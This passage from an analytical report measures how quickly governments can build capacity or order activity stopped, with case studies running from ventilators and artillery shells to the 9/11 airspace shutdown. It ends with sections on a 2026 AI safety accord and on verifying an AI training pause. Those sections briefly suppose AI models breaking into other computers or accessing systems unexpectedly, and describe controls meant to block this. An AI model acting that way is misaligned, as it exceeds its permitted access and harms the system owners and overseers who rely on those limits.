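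The Pentagon sped up the early stages. The median wait for money fell from eight months for requests validated in 2008 to one month for those validated in 2010, after the Pentagon had set up a group of senior officials to oversee many of the requests. The median time to first use fell by less, from 22 months to 17, though it was 12 months for requests validated in 2009. These groups are small, and the later figures include expected dates.

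Projects in the audit also reached first use sooner when their developers worked with Central Command to refine what the troops needed. The median time was 7.5 months with this collaboration and 16 months without it. Closer contact may have prevented false starts, but simpler projects may also have been both easier to discuss and faster to field.

### Ventilators in Britain

The ventilator programmes of 2020 were a civilian version of this process, run under much greater pressure. As Covid-19 spread, governments feared that within weeks hospitals would run out of mechanical ventilators, which take over a patient's breathing.

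Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the first British estimate, on 12 February, was a need for up to 59,000 ventilators (WiredGov, *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*). By early March the estimate was 90,000, while a survey had found at most about 7,400 in England's hospitals. The health department began ordering from its usual suppliers on 3 March, and on 13 March the government decided to get as many ventilators as it could by any available route. The recognition lag was therefore 30 days from the first estimate, or 20 if the early orders count as the decision.

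The next table shows how many ventilators were available to the NHS, Britain's public health service. The May figure comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Summary — Total ventilation capacity* (2025) and the others from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). The last column subtracts the 9,100 ventilators the NHS already had.

| Date in 2020 | Days since 13 March | Ventilators available | Added |
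|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 13 April | 31 | 10,900 | 1,800 |
| 30 April | 48 | 11,500 | 2,400 |
| 19 May | 67 | 13,000 | 3,900 |
| 30 June | 109 | 24,000 | 14,900 |
| About 3 August | 143 | 30,000 | 20,900 |

Covid hospital admissions peaked around 14 April. Of the 1,800 machines added by then, 1,200 were on loan from private hospitals, and the government had bought or built only about 600. About 97% of the new machines it had by early August arrived after the peak.

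No patient is known to have gone without a ventilator, because far fewer patients needed one than the government had feared. On 14 April, 3,880 patients in England were in ventilator beds, 2,849 of them with Covid, and another 2,938 ventilator beds were empty. Under the planners' worst case of 24 March, England alone would have needed 17,500 ventilator beds in mid-April, when the whole United Kingdom had 10,900 ventilators. Thousands of patients would have gone without one despite the emergency programme.

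Reallocating existing resources was much faster than making new ones. Besides borrowing ventilators, the NHS increased its beds for Covid patients from 12,600 to 53,700 between mid-March and mid-April, according to the National Audit Office's *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19*. It did this mainly by discharging patients and postponing operations.

The new machines came from two programmes. In one, the "ventilator challenge", the government asked manufacturers on 16 March to design or build ventilators and received more than 5,000 replies. A panel of doctors, regulators and other experts backed 17 entrants. The government paid their reasonable costs before it knew which designs would work, and placed orders for the first to pass the regulator's tests. Approval can normally take 18 to 24 months, but the regulator handled these designs in weeks.

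All four winning designs were based on existing products. The most successful was a modified anaesthesia machine, which carmakers, aerospace companies and others built in far greater numbers than its designer could have. Officials thought five entirely new designs might also have passed with more time, but by May and June the government no longer needed them. The regulator had revised its specification three times in four weeks, as doctors learned that Covid patients needed more sophisticated machines than the basic model it first described. The government expected to spend £113 million on designs, parts and factory capacity for ventilators it never bought.

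The other programme, which bought ventilators on the world market, was slower. The health department placed most of its orders before 15 April and eventually paid for about 11,100 machines, but only 2,600 had reached the national stock by the end of June. The challenge had supplied 12,300 by then. Established suppliers kept few finished ventilators, and other countries wanted them too. Many of the middlemen who offered machines had no firm stock, and officials spent a long time checking their offers. As in the Pentagon's audit, buyers could not always get existing products quickly.

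By 16 September, only about 2,150 of the new ventilators had gone to the NHS. Most of the rest were deliberately kept in warehouses in case of another wave. The 143 days it took to reach 30,000 machines therefore measure how fast Britain could acquire ventilators, not how fast hospitals could have put them to use. Using a ventilator also requires oxygen, drugs and trained staff. Clinicians were unwilling to use 750 of the purchased machines in intensive care because the makers had designed them for moving patients.

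The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) attributes unnecessary delays in getting ventilators and other equipment to staff partly to inadequate planning. Better planning could have removed some of the first month's delay, but it is less clear how much it would have shortened the three months that the factories needed to produce in volume.

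### Ventilators in the United States

The American health department, HHS, started later and ordered far more. According to Sentinel Colorado's *Becoming king of ventilators may result in unexpected glut*, HHS ordered no new ventilators in 2020 until President Trump issued an order on 27 March. It signed its first big contract three days later. The HHS inspector general's audit, *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, lists ten contracts between 30 March and 28 May, worth nearly $2.9 billion, for about 198,000 ventilators by the end of the year. American companies normally made about 29,000 a year, so HHS was asking for nearly seven years' output in nine months.

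Even if deliveries ran on schedule, little of this equipment could arrive during the first wave, when hospital admissions peaked in April. The American Hospital Association's *HHS to increase Strategic National Stockpile's ventilator count* (2020) gives the schedule for seven of the contracts: 6,190 ventilators by 8 May, another 29,510 by 1 June, and 137,431 in total by the end of the year. More than 95% were due after 8 May. The trade magazine MPO (2020) reported that HHS expected over 41,000 machines by the end of May, including those from its other contracts.

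Published counts of deliveries are patchy. HHS had received just over 4,200 ventilators when makers such as General Electric and Medtronic began supplying the national stockpile (Becker's Hospital Review, *4,200 ventilators have been delivered to national stockpile*). By the end of August, Philips had supplied 12,300 of the 43,000 in its contract, which was on schedule (MD+DI, *HHS Ends Ventilator Contract with Philips*, 2020). HHS then cancelled the other 30,700. MedTech Dive lists nine suppliers under the April contracts, including Philips, and HHS also ended the contracts of two others early. The stockpile still grew to more than 125,000 ventilators (TribLive, *Philips ventilator contract with feds draws sharp criticism from congressional committee*). The exact pace is hard to reconstruct because, as the inspector general found, HHS had not always monitored its contractors properly.

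If the stockpile reached that size around the end of 2020, American industry had made at least four years' worth of ventilators in about nine months. The increase in production came too late for the emergency that prompted it, but the machines were a reserve for later waves, including a larger one that winter.

Some of the extra cost paid for faster delivery, and some probably came from poor bargaining. HHS paid Philips $15,000 for each ventilator, while other American buyers, including some that bought only one, paid as little as $9,237 for the same model. Using existing contracts, the Pentagon's supply agency received 4,200 ventilators on schedule by August for about $10,500 each, according to figures from the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG). These may have been simpler machines, and the order was small, but the agency did not have to negotiate new contracts during a worldwide shortage.

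## How long does it take to build new industrial capacity?

British carmakers and aerospace companies could produce ventilators within months because they already had factories, machines and trained workers. When existing factories can't make enough of something, somebody has to build new ones or re-equip old ones, which usually takes years. A new plant needs a site, a building, machine tools, electricity, raw materials and trained workers. Each has its own lead time, the wait between ordering it and having it.

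### The slowest chain

Engineers plan such projects by finding the critical path, which is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest. They list every task, note which must wait for others, and add up the time along each chain. The plant cannot open until every task on the critical path is complete.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government orders a factory and starts four tasks on the same day. Installing the machines takes three months and can begin only once the building and machine tools are ready. Trial production takes another three months after that, when everything else is in place.

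| Task | Time | Steps that follow | Earliest first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and put up the building | 14 months | installation, trials | month 20 |
| Order machine tools and wait for them | 16 months | installation, trials | month 22 |
| Connect the site to the grid | 20 months | trials | month 23 |
| Hire and train workers | 6 months | trials | month 9 |

The factory can't start producing until month 23 because of the wait for a power connection. That date doesn't change if the government pays extra to get the machine tools in eight months. Halving the wait for power saves only one month, because the machine tools are then the slowest item. Halving the time for all four items brings first output forward to month 14.

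Suppliers' lead times can also delay a factory's output. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, is an extreme case. On 1 May 2022, the Pentagon received money to replace the Stingers it had sent to Ukraine, and it placed an order within 20 days. But Loidolt (2025) explains in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* that the United States had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. Suppliers no longer made some parts of the seeker, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon and the manufacturer expected the first deliveries in mid-2026 at the earliest, so contracting took less than 2% of the expected time from funding to first delivery.

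The Pentagon had known about this problem for decades. After a mobilisation exercise in 1982, it concluded that a six-month industrial surge would yield "only a negligible increase in production". It blamed parts with long lead times, shortages of specialised equipment, and components that only one subcontractor made. Loidolt also cites a 2010s study of 35 important munitions. It found that for 98% of the critical components made by lower-level suppliers, the Pentagon relied on a single source.

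### Three wartime programmes

American arms production as a whole took from mid-1940 to late 1943 to peak. Three programmes within that effort had to create industries that barely existed.

| Programme | Clock starts | First output | Output on the scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | President approves full-scale plants, December 1942 | Plutonium from a pilot reactor, November 1943 (11 months) | Material for three bombs, by August 1945 (31 months) |
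| Synthetic rubber | Attack on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | First bale from a government plant, April 1942 (under 5 months) | More than a year's essential needs, 1944 (2–3 years) |
| Penicillin | British scientists arrive in America, July 1941 | Enough for one patient, March 1942 (8 months) | About 2.3 million doses, June 1944 (35 months) |

President Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb in stages. On 9 October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush, his chief of wartime research, to find out whether a bomb was possible but not to begin production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. He gave a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942 and approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. The first test, on 16 July 1945, came 45 months after the first date, 42 after the second and about 31 after the third. The third date is the best starting point for timing the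 plants, because he committed $500 million to building them then.

The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010) reports that workers broke ground at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943 and that a pilot reactor there was making plutonium by the end of November. A second plant, Y-12, used huge magnets to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. By the end of February 1944 it had produced about 200 grams at 12% purity, enough for samples but far too little for a weapon. The production reactors were at Hanford, Washington, a site approved in January 1943. The first started up in September 1944 and reached full power in February 1945, according to a National Park Service chronology.

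General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saved time by building full-scale plants for several unproven methods at once and skipping the pilot stage for most of them. When copper was scarce, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets for the Y-12 plant. But skipping the pilot stage also caused delays. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited Y-12's first magnets, and Groves had to shut them down in December 1943. The first four sets of magnets did not run together until April, four months late. Another plant, K-25, was held up because nobody could yet make its filter material well enough. In 1944 Groves added one more method and gave the contractor only ninety days to get the new plant running. The deadline was conceivable because K-25's power station could already supply the steam the new plant needed.

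Forecasts of when the bomb would be ready got later as engineers learned more. In July 1941 a British committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. In March 1942 Bush thought 1944 was possible. By December 1942, after a review committee had visited the laboratories, he told Roosevelt to expect bombs in the first half of 1945 and probably no sooner. The first bomb was tested about two weeks after that period ended.

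The synthetic rubber programme began with a clearer warning. Rubber was America's most vulnerable strategic import, and the government started a small stockpile in 1939 (Solo, *Synthetic Rubber*, 1958). In August 1940 companies gave officials preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year. The economist Alexander Field writes that Jesse Jones, who controlled the funding, was slow to act. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber.

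The first bale of synthetic rubber arrived quickly because a few plants were already under construction when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Four plants were running by the end of 1942 but fell short of their combined goal of 120,000 tons a year, and 15 were running a year later, according to the polymer-science teaching site PSLC. The programme had made only about 3,300 tons of the main type of rubber by mid-1942, but by 1945 it was making 756,000 tons, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). Output was about 180,000 tons in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944.

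Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* put essential rubber needs for 1943 at 609,000 tons. The country expected to make only 254,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds that year, but it began the year with 443,000 tons of natural rubber in stock. That stock could cover almost three-quarters of the year's needs, so it protected the country more than the new factories did.

The rubber plants also depended on other new plants for their ingredients. The main type of synthetic rubber is made from butadiene and styrene, so a finished rubber plant could produce nothing without butadiene. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, told the government to adjust the pace of construction at the styrene and rubber plants to get the most rubber in 1943. It also wanted refineries converted to make more butadiene, and "no further substitutions in the plans now laid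 down". Officials needed butadiene made from both petroleum and alcohol. In 1944 the alcohol plants supplied about 64% of the butadiene.

Research was the slow part with penicillin. Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, from the Oxford team that had shown the drug could cure infections, flew to the United States in July 1941 because British firms were too stretched by the war to make it in quantity. Several American companies agreed to cooperate that December. In March 1942 a patient in Connecticut recovered after a treatment that used about half the country's supply.

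In 1941, producers could grow the penicillin mould only on the surface of shallow liquid, so making more of the drug meant filling more bottles, and any factory ordered that year would have been built to hold them. Government researchers in Peoria, Illinois, and several companies then worked out how to grow the mould throughout a deep tank, and a mouldy melon from Peoria yielded a much more productive strain. After that, building went quickly. Pfizer put tanks into a disused ice factory in Brooklyn within months and opened it on 1 March 1944. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 1.6 trillion in 1944.

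### Artillery shells since 2022

The three wartime programmes had the resources of a country fully at war. Western efforts to make more artillery shells for Ukraine are a better guide to what governments can do without converting the whole economy. The standard Western shell is a steel body, 155 mm in diameter, packed with explosive. Shells of this kind have been made for a century, and several factories were already making them, so production should have been easier to expand than most.

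Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) gives American shell output when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* gives the 2023 figure, and Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) gives those for 2024 and 2025. The latest figure is from *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself).

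| Date | American shells a month |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | 14,500 |
| 2023 | more than 28,000 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 |
| Target for October 2025 | 100,000 |

Output nearly tripled in about two and a half years and then stopped growing. The apparent fall in 2026 may only reflect a different way of counting. Either way, four years after the invasion the Army was making little more than a third of what it wanted.

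Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that steel shell bodies are "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) breaks the problem down by plant.

| Plant | Monthly goal for steel bodies | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
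| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The March total is 10,000 higher than the number of finished shells. The figures for the two Pennsylvania plants add up to exactly 36,000, so the Army's figure may leave out Canadian output.

General Dynamics received the first contract for its new Mesquite factory in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, the plant had not made one steel shell body that met the specification. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the Army's reason for choosing the plant's unusual machines. They were already available, so the Army expected to get them working sooner than new standard equipment. But they had been designed for an older shell.

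ProPublica also reported that the machines had never made the newer shell and that the Army never saw a complete production line running before buying. General Dynamics proposed one line, but the Army ordered three. The company missed eight deadlines before the Army stopped work on two of the lines in August 2025. General Dynamics says this account fundamentally mischaracterises what happened. It has since agreed to invest more of its own money in the plant, and Bloomberg reported that the company would replace the machines.

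Groves had also built factories around untested equipment, and some of it failed too. But he was backing several different methods, so when the magnets at Oak Ridge broke down, work on the reactors at Hanford continued. The Army bought three sets of the same untested equipment for Mesquite. That plant accounts for only 30,000 of the 64,000 missing shells, though. At Scranton, an established plant, problems upgrading the equipment left output 20,000 a month below its goal.

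The Army's own plan implies that it will not reach 100,000 shell bodies a month until the end of 2028, more than three years after the original deadline and about six years after the Mesquite contract. The three older plants will make 71,000 a month if they meet their goals. The Army hopes to get another 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028. The inspector general doubted even this timeline, because the Army had not explained how Mesquite would start producing.

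The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month with explosive by December 2027. A new plant in Kansas will add 12,000 of these, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The extra capacity will not increase shell production while there are too few shell bodies to fill. The supply of explosives and propellants might be the next limit. An Army official said in May 2024 that starting up their production still took a long time, Roaten reports in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*.

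Construction can be slow to start even after a contract is signed. In August 2025 the Army announced a $635 million contract for a new shell-filling complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). Workers broke ground eleven months later, on 15 July 2026 (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*).

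Europe missed its deadline by less than the United States did. On 20 March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. Its members had supplied a little over half by the deadline, about 980,000 by mid-November 2024, and a million around the end of that year, about 20 or 21 months after the promise. The promise was easier to keep than the American target because it covered shells from existing stocks as well as new ones. For new production, Mesquite can be compared with the shell factory that the German company Rheinmetall built at Unterlüß, next to one of its existing plants. Rheinmetall broke ground in February 2024 and opened the factory in August 2025. It planned to make 25,000 shells there in the first year and to reach the full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027, about three years after breaking ground.

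Guided missiles take longer than shells. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the manufacturing lead time for America's most advanced missiles at 25 to 51 months. For the Tomahawk cruise missile, the Pentagon's budget allows 34 months from contract to first delivery. The Pentagon is trying to avoid some of this wait by also buying simpler missiles that use fewer scarce parts. Under an agreement signed in May 2026, the manufacturer Anduril is due to deliver the first 1,000 of one such missile in 2027. If it does, buying a simpler missile will have saved more time than speeding up production of the advanced ones.

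### Ten months at Wilhelmshaven

Germany built its first terminal for liquefied natural gas much faster than any of these factories. Russia had supplied about half of Germany's gas imports, nearly all by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where tankers could unload gas from elsewhere. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build terminals. The first, at Wilhelmshaven, opened 293 days later, on 17 December.

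The most complicated part of a gas terminal is the equipment that warms the liquid back into gas. Germany did not have to build this equipment because it leased a ship, the Höegh Esperanza, that had carried it since 2018. The ship could moor at an existing pier for chemical tankers, where workers added a new berth in 194 days. They also laid about 26 kilometres of pipeline to connect the terminal to the gas network.

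Permits would normally have taken longer than the building work. A law that took effect on 1 June 2022 let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for these terminals and shortened the time for objections. The energy company Uniper had also spent years planning a gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven before shelving it in 2021, so much was already known about the site.

Germany had avoided the three slowest steps in the factory example, leaving mostly ordinary construction. This approach works only when someone else has a suitable ship to lease. Few such ships exist, and several European countries wanted one in 2022. By comparison, a permanent terminal on land at Stade, near Hamburg, has been under construction since 2024 and was due to open in 2027.

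Ten months was also only the time until the terminal was first used. It could handle about 5 billion cubic metres of gas a year, roughly a tenth of what Russia had been sending. In 2023, with more terminals open, the terminals together supplied about 7% of Germany's gas imports. Most of the replacement gas came through existing pipelines from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, and households and factories used less gas.

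### Large power transformers

Production of large transformers would be much harder to speed up. These transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, then lower it again near the users. One can weigh several hundred tonnes, and utilities usually order each to fit a particular site. Protecting a grid against sabotage or cyberattacks requires spares, because losing several transformers at once could leave a region short of power for months.

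In 2021 a buyer could typically expect a power transformer in about a year. By the second quarter of 2025 the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. For the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, it was 144 weeks. The International Energy Agency reported waits of up to four years for the largest units. Demand has grown quickly, partly because of new data centres, and manufacturers need a special steel that few mills make and skilled workers to wind the copper coils.

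Much of the current wait for transformers is probably time spent in a queue, since the same factories were delivering in about a year not long ago. A government could get a few transformers sooner by putting its orders first, but other buyers would then wait longer. Increasing the total supply requires new factories, such as the large one in Virginia that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 and expected to start production in 2028.

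Installing a spare transformer can be far quicker than building a new one. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed transformers by road from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Their smaller, lighter units fit on ordinary heavy trucks. But spares still have to be built, so a utility that wants to recover in a week has to order them years before an attack.

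## How fast can governments order something stopped or changed?

A new transformer can take years to arrive, but an order to stop doing something requires no manufacturing. It can take effect as soon as it reaches the people concerned, provided they accept the issuer's authority and someone can check that they obey. Governments had told roughly half the world's people to stay at home by early April 2020, eight months before the first American Covid vaccination outside a trial.

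### American aviation after 11 September 2001

By 9:03 am on 11 September 2001, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, first stopped take-offs. Its head, Jane Garvey, gave the order orally at 9:26 and signed a written version at 9:29, according to the aviation news publisher AIN (2007). A third plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Minutes later the FAA told every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, in what the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) calls the first unplanned shutdown of American airspace. Accounts differ on whether that order came at 9:42 or 9:45, when more than 4,500 aircraft were in the air. The last civilian flight landed at 2:07 pm, less than four and a half hours after the order, according to another chronology from AIN (2007).

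The FAA already had the legal authority, equipment and plan it needed to clear the sky. Federal law had given it control over the use of American airspace since 1958, and its controllers could follow most of the aircraft on radar and talk to the pilots by radio. The plan dated from the Cold War and had last been revised in 1971. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reports that officials put it into effect without formally invoking it, although no field test of such plans had been publicly acknowledged since 1962. Airliners also have to land within hours because their fuel runs out, so the ban on take-offs alone would have emptied most of the sky by that night.

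Even so, the order came too late to prevent any of that morning's attacks. All four hijacked planes had taken off before the first order, and the last crashed at 10:03. Grounding other planes could only prevent further hijackings. The government had a protocol for intercepting hijacked planes, but 9/11 Commission staff judged it "unsuited in every respect" to what happened. It relied on hijackers not trying to hide the aircraft and on officials having time to pass requests through two chains of command.

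Changing how airports and aircraft worked took far longer than stopping the flights.

| Measure | Legal basis | Date | Time since the legal basis or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian aircraft on the ground | FAA's existing powers | 11 September 2001, 2:07 pm | under 4½ hours |
| Government takes over screening contracts | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 19 November 2001 | 17 February 2002 | 90 days |
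| Federal screeners at all 429 main airports | same Act | 19 November 2002 | 12 months |
| Explosives checks on all checked bags | same Act | 31 December 2002 (deadline, later extended for some airports) | over 13 months |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | same Act and an FAA rule of 15 January 2002 | 9 April 2003 (deadline) | nearly 17 months from the Act, 15 from the rule |

Congress needed ten weeks to pass the Act, which created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace the private guards who screened passengers. The first milestone came in February 2002, when the government took over the airlines' contracts with the security companies. Reuters (2002) pointed out that passengers would not notice the change, because the same guards kept working.

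By 31 July 2002, with 70% of the year it was allowed gone, the TSA had only about 4,000 of the 33,000 screeners and supervisors it thought it needed, according to Stefani (2002), in *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*. It then hired roughly 40,000 people in sixteen weeks. Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002) reports that the TSA met the deadline at every airport, after choosing from 1.4 million candidates. The new staff took over checkpoints that were already equipped, so a government that had to build the checkpoints first would have needed longer.

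Equipment was harder to scale up than staff. In June 2002 GAO found that the TSA had 200 large explosives detectors in use out of about 1,100 planned, and 200 smaller machines out of 6,000. Congress later extended the deadline for some airports to the end of 2003. Airlines fitted temporary bars and locks to cockpits in the autumn of 2001. The permanent doors took until 2003 because manufacturers had to design a door that intruders could not force but that would still let air through if the cabin lost pressure. They then had to get each design approved and install it across thousands of aircraft.

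### Emergency directives to federal agencies

CISA has a similar power over government computers. A 2015 law allows the Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part, to issue emergency directives that civilian federal agencies must obey. After Log4Shell, CISA gave agencies six days to deal with their most exposed systems, which was fairly long by its standards.

| Directive | Issued | What agencies had to do | Time allowed |
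|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with internet address records (ED 19-01) | 22 January 2019 | check records, change passwords | 10 working days |
| Zerologon (ED 20-04) | 18 September 2020 | patch the servers that control logins | 3 days |
| SolarWinds (ED 21-01) | 13 December 2020 | disconnect or switch off the software | at once, with a report by noon the next day |
| Ivanti (supplement to ED 24-01) | 31 January 2024 | disconnect remote-access devices | about 2 days |
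| Cisco (ED 25-03) | 25 September 2025 | find and update firewalls | about 1 day |

The directives to disconnect something are the best examples of a fast stop. An agency can unplug a device before a patch exists, although its staff can then no longer use it.

In the SolarWinds case, nearly all the delay came before the decision to switch the software off. SolarWinds made software for managing computer networks, and intruders had hidden code in updates that the company began sending out in March 2020. Nobody noticed for about nine months. Switching the software off closed that way in, but it did not remove intruders who had already moved to other parts of a network.

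The deadlines don't show how long agencies actually take, and there are few public figures on how many agencies meet them. Agencies' own reports can also be wrong. After the Cisco directive, CISA found that some firewalls agencies had reported as patched were running versions still open to the attack. The directives also don't apply to hospitals, power companies or the armed forces, so a one-day deadline for federal agencies is a poor guide to how fast a whole country could disconnect a dangerous product.

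### The White House accord

The American government's main attempt to change how AI companies operate began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised to set internal controls on their models, have an outside auditor assess whether those controls work, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the steps are voluntary and that the companies were already taking some of them in some form. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

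The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Date | Days after signing | What is due | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 93 | internal safety team and outside auditor | appointments |
| 31 December 2026 | 93 | roadmap and timetable for technical controls | a more detailed promise |
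| 31 January 2027 | 124 | minimum internal standards for those controls | written rules |
| 31 January 2027 | 124 | board committee meets to review compliance | an aim |
| none set | – | auditors finish their work | evidence of whether the controls work |

None of these deadlines had arrived when Stan reported on 6 December. If the companies meet them all, the accord will have produced auditors in three months and standards in four. That is quick, but these steps are more like the TSA's takeover of contracts, 90 days after the law, than the arrival of its screeners. An auditor hired on 31 December still has to get access to the models, decide what to test and test it. A standard can require a company to stop its models from breaking into other computers, but the company may still be unable to do so.

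A working control would have to detect or block dangerous behaviour in practice. The White House described controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The roadmaps might include dates for when such controls will be running. Until they do, nobody can measure the time to first use, and there has been no binding decision to measure it from.

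The task force's own timetable is also short. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It commissioned a report on the risks but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, which could shorten the recognition lag even if it stopped nothing by itself.

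### What stopping AI training would require

A company can stop its own work almost at once. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Stopping every large training run is harder, because some of the companies or countries involved might prefer to carry on.

The first obstacle is a lack of authority. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for security agencies to see the most capable models early, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. Congress could pass a law, as it did in 2001, but that took ten weeks even after the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

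The government would also have to know where the computing is. The FAA could see most aircraft on radar, but there was no central register of the millions of AI chips in use when Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They think governments should track chips rather than look for secret data centres. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to follow. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a state might hide twenty small ones with 5,000 chips each and link them for a single training run. Better software also makes hiding easier, because it reduces the number of chips needed. At the rate of improvement they cite, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

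Rival governments would also have to agree, since a country that stopped alone could fall behind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump's doubts about going further: "Why would I want to do anything?" *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which need less political will than a full ban, and then adding restrictions in stages.

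### How long verification would take to set up

Neither side would have much reason to keep such an agreement unless it could check on the other. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon various checks could be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a longer estimate, from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, for controls built into the chips.

| Check | Estimated time | Source |
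|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit declared data centres and count chips | could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Register of who owns each chip and where it is | under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Telling training from other work by measuring chips' power use or communications | under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
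| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including replacing most old ones | Scher and Thiergart |
| Controls built into chips | 1½–4 years of research, then 4 years to spread | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

These are all expert guesses about things nobody has done, so they are less reliable than the airport dates. Scher and Thiergart assume that every major power would have the kind of political will the United States had after 11 September. They also assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection, which is why the chips need so much security testing. The work would take longer with less political will, but checks meant only to catch companies breaking domestic law could be simpler.

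Inspections are possible "at once" in the sense that they need no new technology. Governments would still have to recruit inspectors, agree on access and visit the sites. Even within the United States, the TSA needed a year to staff 429 airports. A first inspection might happen within weeks of an agreement, but inspecting most of the world's AI chips would take much longer.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also find in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks relying on people could come first. Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff need relatively little preparation, but how well these checks work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is behind it. Monitoring devices in or attached to the chips could eventually give stronger evidence, but a state could probably get round them until researchers make substantial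 progress.

### How long a pause could hold

An agreement also has to last as long as it is needed. Most flights in the United States resumed within days of the 2001 shutdown, whereas an AI pause might have to last for years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months ahead. Each can gain by secretly restarting its research, so each pays to monitor the other. The agreement is sustainable while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

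Monitoring becomes more expensive during the pause if both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the country behind would need twelve months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. As the catch-up time shrinks, the leader has to discover cheating sooner to have time to respond. Monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

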